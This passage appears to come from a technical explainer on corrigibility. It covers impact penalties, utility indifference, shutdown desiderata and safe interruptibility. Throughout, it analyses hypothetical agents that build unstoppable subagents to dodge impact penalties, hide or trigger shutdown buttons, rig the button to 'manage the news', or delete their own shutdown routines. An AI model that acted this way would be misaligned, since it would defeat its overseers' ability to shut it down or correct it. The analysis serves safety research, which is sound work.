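So the maker programs the subagent to stand still until it sees that the maker is not going for the red button, and then to pursue the blue one. Since the maker never goes for the red button, this condition doesn't hinder the maker, and it leaves the measurement unchanged.

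Under the simple form of the stepwise baseline, the penalty is even easier to avoid once the subagent is running. The baseline compares the maker's action with doing nothing, so a maker that does nothing gets zero penalty from then on, whatever the subagent does. Armstrong's *Appendix* to the argument describes a corridor lined with alcoves, where any robot that steps into an alcove gains the power to teleport anywhere. An agent under the penalty zigzags down the corridor to keep its distance from the alcoves. If it has spare parts, it instead builds a subagent and then does nothing while the subagent walks straight into an alcove.

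The never-acted baseline leaves some restrictions in place. If the subagent's route led over the red button, the maker could have had the button pressed just by waiting, so the maker's attainable utility would rise and it would incur a penalty. The subagent therefore has to go around the button. Simulating the future with an idle maker has a similar effect, because the subagent can't tell the simulation from reality if the maker really is idle. The remaining restriction is weaker, though. The original agent had to avoid gaining the *power* to change certain things, whereas its subagent may gain that power as long as it doesn't use it on them.

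The penalty also affects how obedient the subagent should be. If the maker could call out an order as the subagent passed the red button, the maker's own attainable utility would be 0.9, and it would be penalized for the gain. To avoid that penalty, it has to give up control of the subagent. The maker can also be penalized for losing power. In another layout, it must give its own legs to the subagent before the subagent can walk, which cuts the maker's attainable utility from 0.206 to zero unless the subagent would still take orders. Because AUP penalizes both gains and losses, the ideal subagent is just obedient enough to keep its maker's abilities at their previous level. Armstrong compares this to carrying very little cash but keeping a bank card.

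An agent under AUP can have a reason to build a helper that ignores its maker, and the penalty does not reward making the helper listen to anyone else. For anyone who wants helpers that people can stop, this is worse than the satisficer's case, where the agent merely has no particular reason to give its helper an off-switch.

Banning subagents wouldn't stop an agent from avoiding the penalty either. The penalty depends on what the agent might do later, so the agent can lower it by limiting its own abilities in advance. For example, an agent that disabled its ability to turn while walking could go straight past the red button, because it could no longer step onto the button.

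### Why the measures differ

For each measure, Armstrong asked whether an agent could build a subagent without triggering the penalty, and whether having the subagent would help the agent avoid the penalty afterwards.

| Measure | Can the agent build one? | Does it gain by building one? |
|---|---|---|
| Many questions | Yes | No |
| Relative reachability | Yes | With the stepwise baseline, yes; with the never-acted baseline, no |
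| Attainable utility | Probably | Yes |

The many-questions measure doesn't stop an AI from quietly building a subagent in its box, because doing so changes none of the answers. But if the subagent then disrupts the Shanghai stock exchange, the penalty rises as much as if the AI had done so itself. The AI gains only if the subagent can get beyond the reach of all the questions, and in that case the AI would want to go there itself. In 2017, Armstrong and Levinstein argued that an AI committed to low impact would make sure its future copies had a low impact too, though they said they didn't find this fully reassuring. The 2020 analysis supports their argument when the copies' effects change the answers.

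Relative reachability, like AUP, is defined by the agent's own options, but it penalizes only the loss of them. If a subagent smashes a vase, its maker is penalized because it can no longer reach any state with the vase whole. If the subagent becomes immensely powerful and smashes nothing, there is no penalty, but relative reachability was never meant to limit power. AUP was meant to do so, and Armstrong therefore thought his results were a much more serious problem for it. The stepwise baseline has a bad entry because it doesn't penalize idle agents. A designer who paired it with the many-questions measure, and looked only one step ahead, would create the same loophole in that measure.

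The "probably" for attainable utility is the least secure entry in the table. Armstrong found his constructions by hand in toy worlds with one auxiliary goal. A real design might use hundreds, and the subagent would have to leave every one undisturbed. He bases the general result on the grounds that nobody has proved it impossible and that a superintelligent agent would be better at this than he is. He adds that almost any useful act triggers some penalty, so the subagent only has to make the penalty smaller than it would otherwise be. His argument is plausible for a very capable agent but gives little reason to expect the same of a weak one.

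### Replies and attempted repairs

Commenting on *Appendix*, Turner didn't dispute the problem. He wrote that the agent can make the formal measure of its power stop tracking its actual power, and that solving this was probably the main open challenge left in impact measurement. He was still hopeful because he thought the problem came from a flawed design choice rather than the much harder problem of specifying human values. A commenter also noted that Armstrong had widened the agent's range of actions by letting it write arbitrary programs for a subagent and give the subagent orders. This fairly describes how Armstrong's worlds differ from the grid games AUP had passed, where the robot could only move or wait.

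Flo, who summarised the argument for the Alignment Newsletter, wondered why the subagent would be so lightly constrained, since weakening its maker should bring a heavy penalty. Armstrong replied that the subagent shares its maker's whole goal, including the penalty, but the penalty refers to the maker's abilities, not the subagent's. He later concluded that the subagent might need no constraint after its first action. It could be enough for the subagent to take itself apart if its maker pursued an auxiliary goal on the next turn.

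The natural fix is to penalise the combined power of the agent and subagent. Armstrong considered adding the subagent's own attainable utility to the sum, but ran into the old problem of defining a subagent. The subagent might have no choices to measure, as with a machine that only goes straight ahead or a boulder that the agent has set rolling past the red button. It makes no sense to ask how well a boulder could pursue another goal. Counting the power of everything in the world avoids having to define a subagent, but it includes people's power, so the agent would have a reason to keep people from becoming more capable.

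The remaining measures track the world instead of the agent, and somebody has to choose what they track. In an AXRP interview (2021), Krakovna doubted that any impact measure could be both useful and independent of what people value. If she is right, the many-questions measure works against subagents only to the extent that its questions cover the things people would mind losing. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) keeps the form of the AUP penalty but replaces the agent's own attainable utilities with scores from outside evaluators, such as smaller language models. An evaluator could penalise a plan for leaving an unstoppable program behind, if it could recognise the program in the plan.

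## How utility indifference is constructed

Caps, thresholds and impact penalties are supposed to keep an agent from doing more than its task requires, but none of them covers every case. Utility indifference is meant for when one of them has failed and someone tries to shut the agent down. The designer has to write a utility function that gives the agent no reason to interfere with the shutdown.

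### Joining two utility functions with a button

The obvious approach uses two utility functions. The normal utility, $U_N$, describes the job. The shutdown utility, $U_S$, gives a high score for shutting down safely and a low score for anything else. The designer joins them with a button:

$$U = \begin{cases} U_N & \text{if nobody presses the button} \\ U_S & \text{if somebody presses it} \end{cases}$$

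The joint function improves on adding a shutdown routine to a paperclip maximiser because, according to Arbital, an agent with this function would write its own shutdown routine if its code lacked one. But one branch will usually have higher expected utility than the other, which gives the agent a reason to try to bring it about.

Suppose a paperclip agent can leave the button alone, in which case there is a 50% chance that somebody presses it. If nobody does, the agent's normal utility is 10. The agent can also give up 1 unit of normal utility either to hide the button, which cuts the chance of a press to 10%, or to alarm people, which raises it to 90%. The last two columns show the agent's expected utility when a safe shutdown is worth 2 and when it is worth 20.

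| Action | Chance of a press | Shutdown worth 2 | Shutdown worth 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 50% | 6 | 15 |
| Hide the button | 10% | 8.3 | 10.1 |
| Alarm people | 90% | 2.7 | 18.9 |

The agent hides the button when shutdown is worth little and alarms people when it is worth a lot. Soares and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. Their Theorem 1 covers any action that reduces normal utility and makes a press less likely. The agent prefers that action to leaving things alone if the value of shutdown is low enough. Under Theorem 2, the agent will give up some normal utility to make a press more likely if the value of shutdown is high enough.

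In the example, the two levels are 7.75 and 10.25, and any shutdown value between them keeps the agent from interfering. But this range narrows as the agent loses less utility by interfering. If hiding the button or alarming people reduced its utility by only 0.01 instead of 1, the value of shutdown would have to lie between about 9.98 and 10.00.

An agent that wants somebody to press the button may be as dangerous as one that doesn't. If it can't reach the button, it can deliberately cause harm until its programmers press it. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) illustrates both errors with a small grid world, where an agent heading for a target must cross a tile that sometimes triggers a shutdown request. An agent penalised for refusing requests takes a detour to a switch that disables them, while one rewarded for accepting them loops back over the tile to trigger more.

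A designer could add penalties for hiding the button, deceiving the programmers and so on. Soares and colleagues think this is the wrong approach, because the agent would look for loopholes, as it would under a ban on subagents. They want an agent that never looks for them. They compare adding penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil.

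In the simplest case, the designer can do this by making shutdown worth exactly as much as the best outcome available without a press, which is 10 in the example. This works only if the designer knows that figure in advance and it stays the same. If the agent won the lottery, it could expect far more than 10 from carrying on, so it would have a reason to avoid shutdown. A heavy loss would give it a reason to get itself switched off. The value of shutdown therefore has to change with the agent's prospects.

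### Five desiderata

Soares and colleagues list what a joint utility function $U$ should do:

1. It gives the agent a reason to shut down if somebody presses the button.
2. It gives the agent no reason to prevent a press.
3. It gives the agent no reason to press the button itself or to cause a press in some other way.
4. It gives the agent a reason to build subagents and successors only if they obey shutdown commands too.
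5. Otherwise, the agent maximises $U_N$.

Desideratum 4 rules out the paperclip agent that builds a second factory with no shutdown function. Soares and colleagues knew of no design that met all five desiderata.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the 2015 list's requirement that the agent must not cause a shutdown request, because it may be good for an agent to encourage shutdown when its actions would otherwise lead to catastrophe. It also ties the remaining requirements to particular circumstances, since people may want different shutdown behaviour in different situations. The 2015 list is stricter because its designers don't trust $U_N$, which they describe as a first attempt at stating the programmers' goals. An agent that decided for itself when to seek shutdown would be relying on $U_N$.

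The list also assumes a satisfactory $U_S$, which Soares and colleagues admit is unrealistic. If somebody presses the button when an agent is halfway through constructing a building, stopping all its heavy machinery at once could endanger people nearby. Dismantling the building could require parts of the agent to keep running for days.

### Armstrong's 2010 construction

Five years earlier, Armstrong (2010) had proposed a way to make the value of shutdown rise and fall with the agent's prospects. *Utility indifference* describes somebody with a finger on a detonator, ready to blow up an AI at the first hint of defection. This threat achieves little against a very intelligent AI, which can first take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. But if the AI valued being blown up as much as defecting successfully, it would most likely defect without interfering with the explosives,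 since a simpler plan is less likely to fail.

Designers who knew the utility of defection could set the utility of destruction to match it. Armstrong observed that they would then do better to set the utility of defection to zero or minus infinity and be done with it. He wanted a method for utility functions too complicated for people to follow. His construction works like this:

1. Choose a chance event $X$ and arrange matters so that the AI's explosives will almost certainly go off if $X$ happens.
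2. Sort the possible worlds into groups that share the same history up to the moment that decides $X$. The worlds in a group differ only in whether $X$ happens and in what comes afterwards.
3. For each group, work out the average utility of the worlds without $X$, written $U(E_0)$, and of the worlds with $X$, written $U(E_1)$. Both averages weight each world by its probability.
4. Leave the worlds without $X$ as they are, and add the difference between the averages to every world with $X$.

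If $u$ is the original utility function and $v$ the corrected one, each world $\omega$ in which $X$ happens gets

$$v(\omega) = u(\omega) - U(E_1) + U(E_0)$$

For example, suppose that in one group the agent's expected utility is 10 without $X$ and 2 with it, so the correction adds 8 to every world with $X$. If there are two such worlds, equally likely and worth 0 and 4, the correction raises them to 8 and 12. Their average is now 10, the same as without $X$. The gap between them is still 4, so after $X$ has happened the agent ranks its remaining options as it would without the correction.

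Grouping worlds by history lets the correction depend on what has already happened to the agent. In another group, a fire has destroyed most of the agent's wire, and its expected utility is 3 without $X$ and 2 with it, so the correction is only 1. If every group had the same correction of 8, the agent would prefer $X$ after the fire.

If $p$ is the probability of $X$, the agent's expected utility in the original group was

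$$p \times 2 + (1-p) \times 10 = 10 - 8p$$

so it would have given up as much as 7.2 units to reduce $p$ from 90% to zero. After the correction, its expected utility is 10 whatever $p$ is. Armstrong's theorem states that a maximiser with the corrected utility function makes the same decisions before $X$ whatever the probability of $X$. New information doesn't upset this. The worlds in a group look identical until $X$, so anything the agent learns before then either rules out the whole group or leaves all of it standing.

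Armstrong recommended a quantum measurement for $X$, or failing that a coin toss in a chaotic environment. One reason was to keep the probability of $X$ constant. Another was to avoid dividing zero by zero when calculating the correction. If the AI could predict $X$, it might work out beforehand that $X$ was certain. The correction would then need the average utility of worlds without $X$, which is undefined when those worlds have probability zero.

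People couldn't sort all possible worlds into groups, so the AI would have to do much of the sorting, and Armstrong called delegating it potentially dangerous. He showed that the AI could at least start with coarse groups and refine them later. For example, the AI might not yet be able to distinguish two equally likely histories, one with a utility of 10 without $X$ and 2 with it, and the other with 6 and 4. It then treats them as a single group with averages of 8 and 3 and adds 5. When it learns to tell them apart, it adds 8 to one and 2 to the other, which still averages 5, so the earlier calculation wasn't wrong. Designers who have a cruder, readable version of the AI's utility function can use the same fact as a check, because the two averages should match for any collection of groups they can pick out.

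He was less confident about an AI that improves itself. He described the correction as a filter that doesn't change a utility function it has already filtered. He thought that an AI with a filtered utility function would normally replace it only with another filtered one, unless it had a special reason not to, such as a rival that had sworn to blow up AIs of this kind. But he warned that this isn't automatically true. The AI could also comply with the filter but still defeat its purpose, for instance by raising the utility of defecting in worlds where nothing ever decides $X$, since the correction doesn't affect those worlds. He ended his report by urging great care with a self-improving AI.

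### The 2015 version

Soares and colleagues replaced the chance event with the button itself. In their model, the agent takes an action $a_1$. It then makes an observation $o$, which includes whether somebody has pressed the button, and takes a final action $a_2$. Its utility function is

$$U(a_1, o, a_2) = \begin{cases} U_N(a_1, o, a_2) & \text{if nobody presses the button} \\ U_S(a_1, o, a_2) + f(a_1) & \text{if somebody presses it} \end{cases}$$

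where the correction term is

$$f(a_1) = E[U_N \mid \text{no press};\, a_1] - E[U_S \mid \text{press};\, a_1]$$

The positive term in $f$ gives the agent the utility it could have expected if nobody had pressed the button, so it has no reason to prevent a press. The negative term subtracts the utility it expects from shutting down, which removes any reason to cause a press. If these expected utilities are 10 and 2 respectively, $f$ is 8, as in Armstrong's version.

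The term $f$ depends only on $a_1$, so it is a constant by the time the agent chooses $a_2$. The agent's choice after a press therefore depends on $U_S$ alone, and an agent that sees somebody press the button acts like an agent whose only utility function is $U_S$ (Theorem 3). This is why the definition is not circular, even though $f$ is defined using the agent's action after a press, and the agent chooses that action using $U$, which contains $f$.

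The main result then takes two lines:

$$E[U \mid \text{no press};\, a_1] = E[U_N \mid \text{no press};\, a_1]$$

$$E[U \mid \text{press};\, a_1] = E[U_S \mid \text{press};\, a_1] + f(a_1) = E[U_N \mid \text{no press};\, a_1]$$

The branches have equal expected utility, so the overall expected utility of $a_1$ is $E[U_N \mid \text{no press};\, a_1]$ however likely a press is. By Theorem 4, the agent therefore always prefers the action with the higher expected normal utility given that nobody presses the button. In the earlier table, leaving the button alone now scores 10, while hiding it and alarming people both score 9. The agent would leave the button alone even if interfering lowered this score by only a millionth of a unit.

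Theorem 5 shows that the agent acts exactly like a $U_N$-maximiser that believes nobody will press the button, until it finds out about the button. If nobody presses it, the agent continues in the same way. An agent recounting its ten paperclips would therefore go on recounting, and it would still build the laboratory if an ordinary maximiser would. But it wouldn't use any resources to protect itself from the person coming to switch it off.

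Utility indifference satisfies desideratum 1 and, on a reasonable reading, desideratum 5. It removes the most obvious motives for violating desiderata 2 and 3, but Soares and colleagues found that the agent can still gain by arranging for the button to be pressed when it gets bad news, such as a coin landing the wrong way up. It doesn't meet desideratum 4 at all, because an agent that ignores the possibility of a button press won't give up anything to make its subagents stoppable.

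Acting as though nobody will press the button also has drawbacks for the agent's users. In the lecture slides *The Off-Switch Problem*, Nalisnick notes that people may want an agent to know that they can switch it off, and that the method needs a vigilant human to inspect what the agent has done and press the button when necessary. Carey and Everitt (2023) argue in *Human Control* that indifference removes the agent's incentive to influence the instruction it receives, but gives it no incentive to make sure that the instruction is the right one. An indifferent agent has no reason to lie to its operators to avoid shutdown, but unless $U_N$ rewards keeping them informed, the agent also has no reason to tell them that something has gone wrong.

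### Longer tasks and the timing of the correction

A real agent acts more than twice. Soares and colleagues mention that $f$ would then need its positive and negative parts for every partial history, and leave the details aside. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, work out a version for an agent that takes many actions and switches from one reward function, $R$, to another, $R'$, after a fixed time. Just after the switch, the agent receives a one-off corrective reward:

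$$C = V^*(R) - V(R')$$

Here $V^*(R)$ is the highest value the agent could have expected under the old reward function, and $V(R')$ is the value it expects under the new one. The formula has the same form as $f$. The agent provably acts optimally for $R$ before the switch and for $R'$ afterwards.

One example is a robot at a concert. At the door it gives wristbands to people it takes for adults, and later it works at the bar, where it gets a reward of 1 for each drink it serves to somebody with a wristband. Half the visitors are adults, and looks correctly show whether a visitor is an adult two times out of three. The robot loses 1 each time it asks for identification and each time a human inspector catches a mistake, but the inspector checks only one visitor in a hundred. A robot that maximizes its total reward from both jobs gives everybody a wristband, because this earns 0.99 per visitor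 on average, compared with about 0.50 for giving wristbands only to people who look adult.

The corrective reward cancels any reward the robot expects to get at the bar. At the door, giving everybody a wristband now has an expected score of −1/200 and judging by looks has one of −1/300, so the robot judges by looks. At the bar it still serves anybody who has a wristband. The correction therefore works for changes of task as well as for shutdown, and Armstrong and O'Rourke stress that designers can use it without understanding the reward function in detail.

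They also found a weakness that supports Armstrong's caution about self-improving agents. The corrected reward isn't stable, because an agent that deleted $C$ from its own code would neither gain nor lose any expected reward. They suggest cancelling slightly less than all of $V(R')$, which should make the correction more stable and probably leave the agent's behaviour unchanged. Hudson's transformation, a more recent method related to indifference, also avoids an exact tie. It rewards each action according to how well the agent could expect to do on its original goal if it refused all updates, whether or not it refuses them, and adds a small bonus for accepting.

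The point at which the designer measures the agent's expected utility also matters. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a naive version in which the reward for shutting down equals the utility the agent would expect once it has reached the button. For example, an agent might expect 10 if all goes well, but only 6 after somebody walks over to the button, because that is evidence of a fault in its plan. Setting the shutdown reward to 6 makes the agent indifferent at the button, but it would still give up almost 4 units to avoid getting there, or to turn itself into an agent without a button. The paper's suggested alternative is to set the reward to what the agent would expect if it avoided shutdown. The 2015 formula similarly compares a press with the case where nobody presses.

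### Safe interruptibility

Utility indifference assumes that designers can write an agent's utility function and that the agent can calculate expected utilities from it. Many real systems learn by trial and error instead, and repeated interruptions can change what they learn in ways nobody intended. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. A trip outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors, although nobody wanted to discourage it from going out.

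"Safely Interruptible Agents" calls an agent safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, it learns to act as well as it would if nobody were ever going to interrupt it again. This is the trial-and-error counterpart of Theorem 5. Each interruption temporarily replaces the agent's way of choosing actions with another, such as "stop moving", and no compensating reward is added. To the agent, it looks as if it had decided to stop, so the interruption is part of the agent instead of part of the environment it is learning about.

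Whether this is enough depends on how the agent learns. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard algorithms that keep a table of estimates, $Q(s,a)$, of how much reward follows from taking action $a$ in situation $s$. After each step, they move the estimate towards a target:

$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') \qquad \text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma\, Q(s', a_{\text{next}})$$

Here $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ is the new situation, and $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Q-learning uses the best action available in the new situation, while Sarsa uses the action the agent takes next, even if an interruption forced it.

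Suppose the robot has just stepped outside, where carrying a box is worth 1 and standing still is worth 0, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. Q-learning values the step at 0.9 whether or not somebody then forces the robot to stand still. If somebody forces it to stand still half the time, Sarsa's estimate settles at about 0.45, and the robot starts to avoid going outside.

Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa is not. A small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too: it updates its table with an action drawn from its own policy instead of the forced action. The proofs assume that the agent continues to explore every action in every situation. An agent that is always interrupted at a certain spot would never learn what lies beyond it, so interruptions must sometimes fail to take effect, though the chance of this can shrink towards zero over time.

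They also extend the result to an idealised agent, impossible to build, that learns to act well in every deterministic environment a computer could simulate. They offer it as a counterexample to the claim that a superintelligent agent would have to resist shutdown. They were unsure whether other types of learning algorithm could be made safe as easily, particularly those that adjust the agent's behaviour directly without keeping a table of values. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) describes a test for this, in which an agent must pass through a corridor with a 50% chance of interruption, but can first take a longer path to a button that disables the interruptions. According to that paper, Q-learning is safe here, but Sarsa and policy gradient (a common method that adjusts behaviour directly) are not unless modified. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*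 (2017) considers several agents learning together, where interrupting some of them may change the behaviour the whole group learns.

An agent that learns as if interruptions never happened won't prepare for them. If operators switch a robot off at two o'clock every morning, they will want it to put down whatever it is carrying first. Orseau and Armstrong acknowledge that such scheduled interruptions may need a completely different solution.

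MIRI's *New paper: "Safely interruptible agents"* (2016) called the work only a new approach to corrigibility. The press reported that it had solved the problem of building off-switches into AI, a claim that Arbital says neither researcher made. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) describes the question more narrowly, as one of when people can switch an agent off without interfering with what it learns. Whether a capable agent would let people switch it off is a separate question.

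Arbital's explanation of the gap is that these algorithms are interruptible because they cannot foresee interruption. A Q-learner assumes at every step that it will take the best action next, so it cannot represent the possibility that something will stop it. Hudson makes the same point about the formal setting, which has to leave both the agent and the shutdown signals out of the world the agent reasons about. An agent that can rewrite its own code needs a model of that code, including the interruption routine, so it can foresee the routine's effect before anybody has used it. The theorems about Q-learning and Sarsa don't cover an agent that can delete the routine or write a second program without one.

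## Why an indifferent agent neglects the shutdown of its subagents

The 2015 version of utility indifference covers agents that can foresee their own shutdown and write other programs. The theorems about Q-learning and Sarsa do not cover such agents. The correction term makes shutdown as good for the agent as continuing to run, so the agent gains nothing by avoiding shutdown. For the same reason, it gains nothing by preparing for shutdown, such as by giving a subagent an off-switch.

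### The construction site

Soares and colleagues describe an agent that is about to start a construction project and will write new software to control all the heavy machinery. It can design the software so that the machines come to a safe halt when somebody presses the shutdown button, but this takes some extra time and computing power. To see what the agent does, suppose the two designs have these values:

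| | Software that obeys shutdown | Software that ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Normal utility if nobody presses | 10 | 10.1 |
| Shutdown utility if somebody presses | 1 | −1000 |
| Correction term | 9 | 1010.1 |
| Total if somebody presses | 10 | 10.1 |

For the software that ignores shutdown, the correction term is 10.1 − (−1000) = 1010.1. Adding it to −1000 gives 10.1, so the agent expects 10.1 whether or not anybody presses the button. The obedient software gives it 10 either way, so the agent builds its machines with the software that ignores shutdown.

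The numbers don't matter. Let $v_N(a)$ be the normal utility the agent expects from action $a$ if nobody presses the button, and $v_S(a)$ the shutdown utility it expects if somebody does. Compare a careless action $a$ with a careful action $b$, where

$$\varepsilon = v_N(a) - v_N(b) > 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \delta = v_S(b) - v_S(a) > 0$$

Theorem 6 states that the agent prefers the careless action, however small $\varepsilon$ is and however large $\delta$ is. The proof is one line, because the shutdown utility cancels:

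$$v_S(a) + f(a) = v_S(a) + v_N(a) - v_S(a) = v_N(a)$$

The same holds for $b$, so the careless action is ahead by $\varepsilon$ in both branches. On the construction site, $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and $\delta$ is 1001.

The correction fully offsets any utility the agent loses from damage its unstoppable machines do after a press. If the designers change the −1000 to −1,000,000, the correction grows to match. Making the shutdown utility stricter or more detailed therefore can't solve the problem, because those changes affect only what the agent does after the press.

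The uncorrected joint function handles the construction site better. If the probability of a press is $p$, an agent without the correction prefers the obedient software whenever $1001p$ is greater than $0.1(1-p)$, which holds for any $p$ above about one in ten thousand. MIRI's researchers explain the general point in the online resources for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which the 2025 post *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* reproduces. An agent that maximises the joint function expects a lower score from helpers that ignore the button, so it builds helpers that follow the joint function too. However, it also tries to control the button. The correction removes its reason to do that, but also removes its reason to build helpers that can be stopped.

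Indifference also removes a weaker reason for an agent to ensure that its subagents can be shut down. Soares and colleagues mention in passing that an agent might put extra effort into a subagent's off-switch to convince its programmers that it is safe, making them less likely to press the button. An agent that wants to stay on benefits from that reassurance, but an indifferent one does not.

### Two requirements that conflict

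Theorem 6 follows directly from Desideratum 5, the designers' requirement that the agent otherwise maximise $U_N$. In the 2015 design, this means acting exactly like a $U_N$-maximiser until somebody presses the button. A true $U_N$-maximiser takes an action worth 0.1 more under $U_N$, regardless of its value under $U_S$, but Desideratum 4 requires the agent to give up that 0.1. Soares and colleagues conclude that the two requirements are in direct opposition.

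The agent has nothing against off-switches as such. If the cheapest software on the market happens to have a good one, the agent will buy it and leave the switch in place. Designers could take advantage of this by giving the agent a tested shutdown routine to copy into everything it builds. But this works only if the routine has no downside for the agent, and it takes up a little memory and might halt a crane by mistake. Those are pure losses in the only future the agent plans for, where nobody ever presses the button. The agent might still include the routine if customers or inspectors refused machinery without one, but only because $U_N$ happened to reward it, and the designers added the button because they didn't trust $U_N$.

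The agent's own code has the same weakness. Soares and colleagues point out that as the agent acquires hardware, starts new processes or rewrites its source code, it won't accept even the slightest inconvenience to preserve its shutdown behaviour. For example, it has a reason to delete its own shutdown routine if doing so saves a few bytes.

### The laboratory that keeps counting

The agent that has put ten paperclips in a tray and recounted them three times still gives a one-in-100,000 chance to an error. It can raise its chance of success by almost that much by building a laboratory and writing a program to run it indefinitely. If an off-switch for the laboratory would add a one-in-a-billion chance that the program halts before it catches a mistake, the agent leaves the switch out. When somebody sees the laboratory being built and presses the agent's shutdown button, the agent stops recounting,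 but the laboratory keeps going.

The agent's next step depends on $U_S$. If $U_S$ depends only on whether the original computer is off, the agent switches itself off and leaves the laboratory running. Soares and colleagues use a broader $U_S$, which also gives a low score if the agent has built something that can't be shut down. By Theorem 3, an agent with this $U_S$ would try to stop the laboratory after the press. It might succeed, but its utility function gave it no reason to make that easy beforehand. It might also have to keep running for days to stop its own machinery, even though the button is meant to shut it down.

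A small incentive would be enough to restrain this agent, because its goal is bounded and any other consideration worth more than 0.00001 outweighs another recount. By Theorem 6, the shutdown utility can't supply that incentive, because it has no weight before the button is pressed. A penalty for unstoppable laboratories would have to go into $U_N$, and its designer would have to define what counts as a laboratory, contractor or program of the agent's making.

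### Managing the news

The agent acts as though nobody will press its shutdown button, and it can exploit this assumption. In an example from Soares and colleagues, someone is about to toss a coin, and $U_N$ is 10 if it lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. The agent can either watch or build an arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails.

Before the press, the agent maximises the normal utility it expects given that the button stays unpressed. If it only watches, the coin is as likely to be heads as tails, so it expects 5. If it builds the arm and the button stays unpressed, the coin must have come up heads:

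$$E[U_N \mid \text{no press};\, \text{watch}] = 0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 0 = 5$$

$$E[U_N \mid \text{no press};\, \text{arm}] = 1 \times 10 + 0 \times 0 = 10$$

So the agent builds the arm. The coin still comes up tails half the time. When it does, the agent shuts down and the correction term adds the 10 it would have got from heads.

Soares and colleagues call this managing the news. The philosopher David Lewis used the phrase in 1981 to criticise evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news about the world. An agent could spend its whole budget on a lottery ticket and arrange for the shutdown button to be pressed if the ticket loses. It would rate this plan as highly as a certain win, however unlikely a win is.

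The opposite arrangement gives the agent a reason to prevent the button from being pressed. If somebody has already built an arm that presses the button on heads, the agent expects 0 with the arm and 5 without it, so it removes the arm. Likewise, if the programmers would shut the agent down whenever an outcome scored very high on $U_N$, the agent has a reason to change the programmers. If the agent can't reach the button, it can commit itself to doing something destructive after every disappointment so that the programmers press it. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* gives the example of an AI that terrifies its user after each setback.

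Even the paperclip agent could manage the news by rigging the shutdown button to be pressed when it finds an error. Suppose it is 99% sure of its first count and can make one recount that catches 90% of errors. If it repairs whatever the recount finds, the probability of success rises to 0.999. If it connects the recount to the button and repairs nothing, the probability of success given no press is 0.99/0.991, or about 0.99899. Rigging the button uses less wire than fixing the paperclips and scores almost as well.

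Armstrong's 2010 construction had some protection against this, because it compared only worlds with the same history and used a chance event that the agent couldn't influence. With the arm in place, every history in which the coin lands tails leads to a press, so those histories include no worlds without a press to average, and the correction is undefined. A quantum measurement avoids this problem because it is unconnected to anything the agent does. But people want a button they can press in response to what the agent does, so its presses will be connected to events the agent cares about.

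Soares and colleagues thought managing the news might be fixable, perhaps with a different kind of conditional reasoning. They were less hopeful about subagents, because compensating the agent for utility lost through shutdown is central to how indifference works. They added that Armstrong's own version avoids the neglect of subagents, though the agent still acts as if it had false beliefs and so takes bad gambles. They cite a then-unpublished paper, apparently *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015), which presents an indifferent agent with no motive to manipulate how it acquires its values. The remark doesn't fit the 2010 construction, because an agent of that kind makes the same decisions whatever the probability of the chance event, including zero, and so has no reason to prepare for that event.

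Carey and Everitt list Koen Holtman's 2020 design among the utility indifference methods, which they say need not give an agent any incentive to avoid creating incorrigible subagents. According to Hudson, the design adds a term to the agent's utility function that cancels the expected effect of a change of goal. Hudson objects that it runs into much the same restriction as safe interruptibility. This matters for subagents because an agent whose model of the world has no shutdown signal can't represent whether a subagent would obey one.

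### Recalculating the correction

The three-step model computes the correction once, but over a longer task the agent has to keep recalculating it. Arbital reports an argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Benja Fallenstein, two of the 2015 paper's co-authors, that recalculating it repeatedly causes problems however the designer implements it.

The agent that expects 10 from carrying on and 2 from shutting down has a correction of 8. Suppose a fire would cut that correction to 1. In one design, the agent judges the future by its current correction. On Monday, with a correction of 8, it wants somebody to press the button if there is a fire on Tuesday. It also knows that by Tuesday it will use the new correction and no longer care whether anybody does. It therefore has a reason to commit itself in advance, for example by building a subagent on Monday that will press the button if the smoke alarm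 goes off.

In the other design, the utility function already includes the corrections the agent will use later. This makes the agent's plans consistent over time, but the agent can foresee that anything that makes shutdown worse will also raise the correction. If deleting its shutdown function lowers the shutdown utility from 2 to −1000, the correction rises from 8 to 1010 and the agent loses nothing. The construction site example has the same problem, but with machinery instead of the agent's own code. Arbital's entry generalizes this to the rule "never put a negative sign in front of a utility function".

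More recently, a commenter under *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* wrote that Armstrong's indifference, with a known tweak to prevent managing the news, fully solves the narrow problem of swapping one utility function for another at any moment without giving the AI an incentive to control the button. That may be right, but the problem is indeed narrow. An agent that is compensated exactly whenever the swap comes has no reason to prepare for it, and it loses no utility if a subagent can't be swapped.

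### Fixed weights

A designer can avoid the minus sign by not compensating the agent at all. In fixed-weight mixing, another proposal that Arbital discusses, the agent scores every action as if the button had a fixed chance of being pressed, such as 25%:

$$0.75\, E[U_N \mid \text{no press};\, a] + 0.25\, E[U_S \mid \text{press};\, a]$$

The agent has no reason to make a button press more or less likely, because the weights stay at 0.75 and 0.25 whatever it does. It also has reason to build software that obeys shutdown. On the construction site, the obedient software scores 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 1 = 7.75, and the software that ignores shutdown scores 0.75 × 10.1 − 0.25 × 1000, or about −242. Nothing cancels the −1000, so the agent gives up 0.1 to avoid it.

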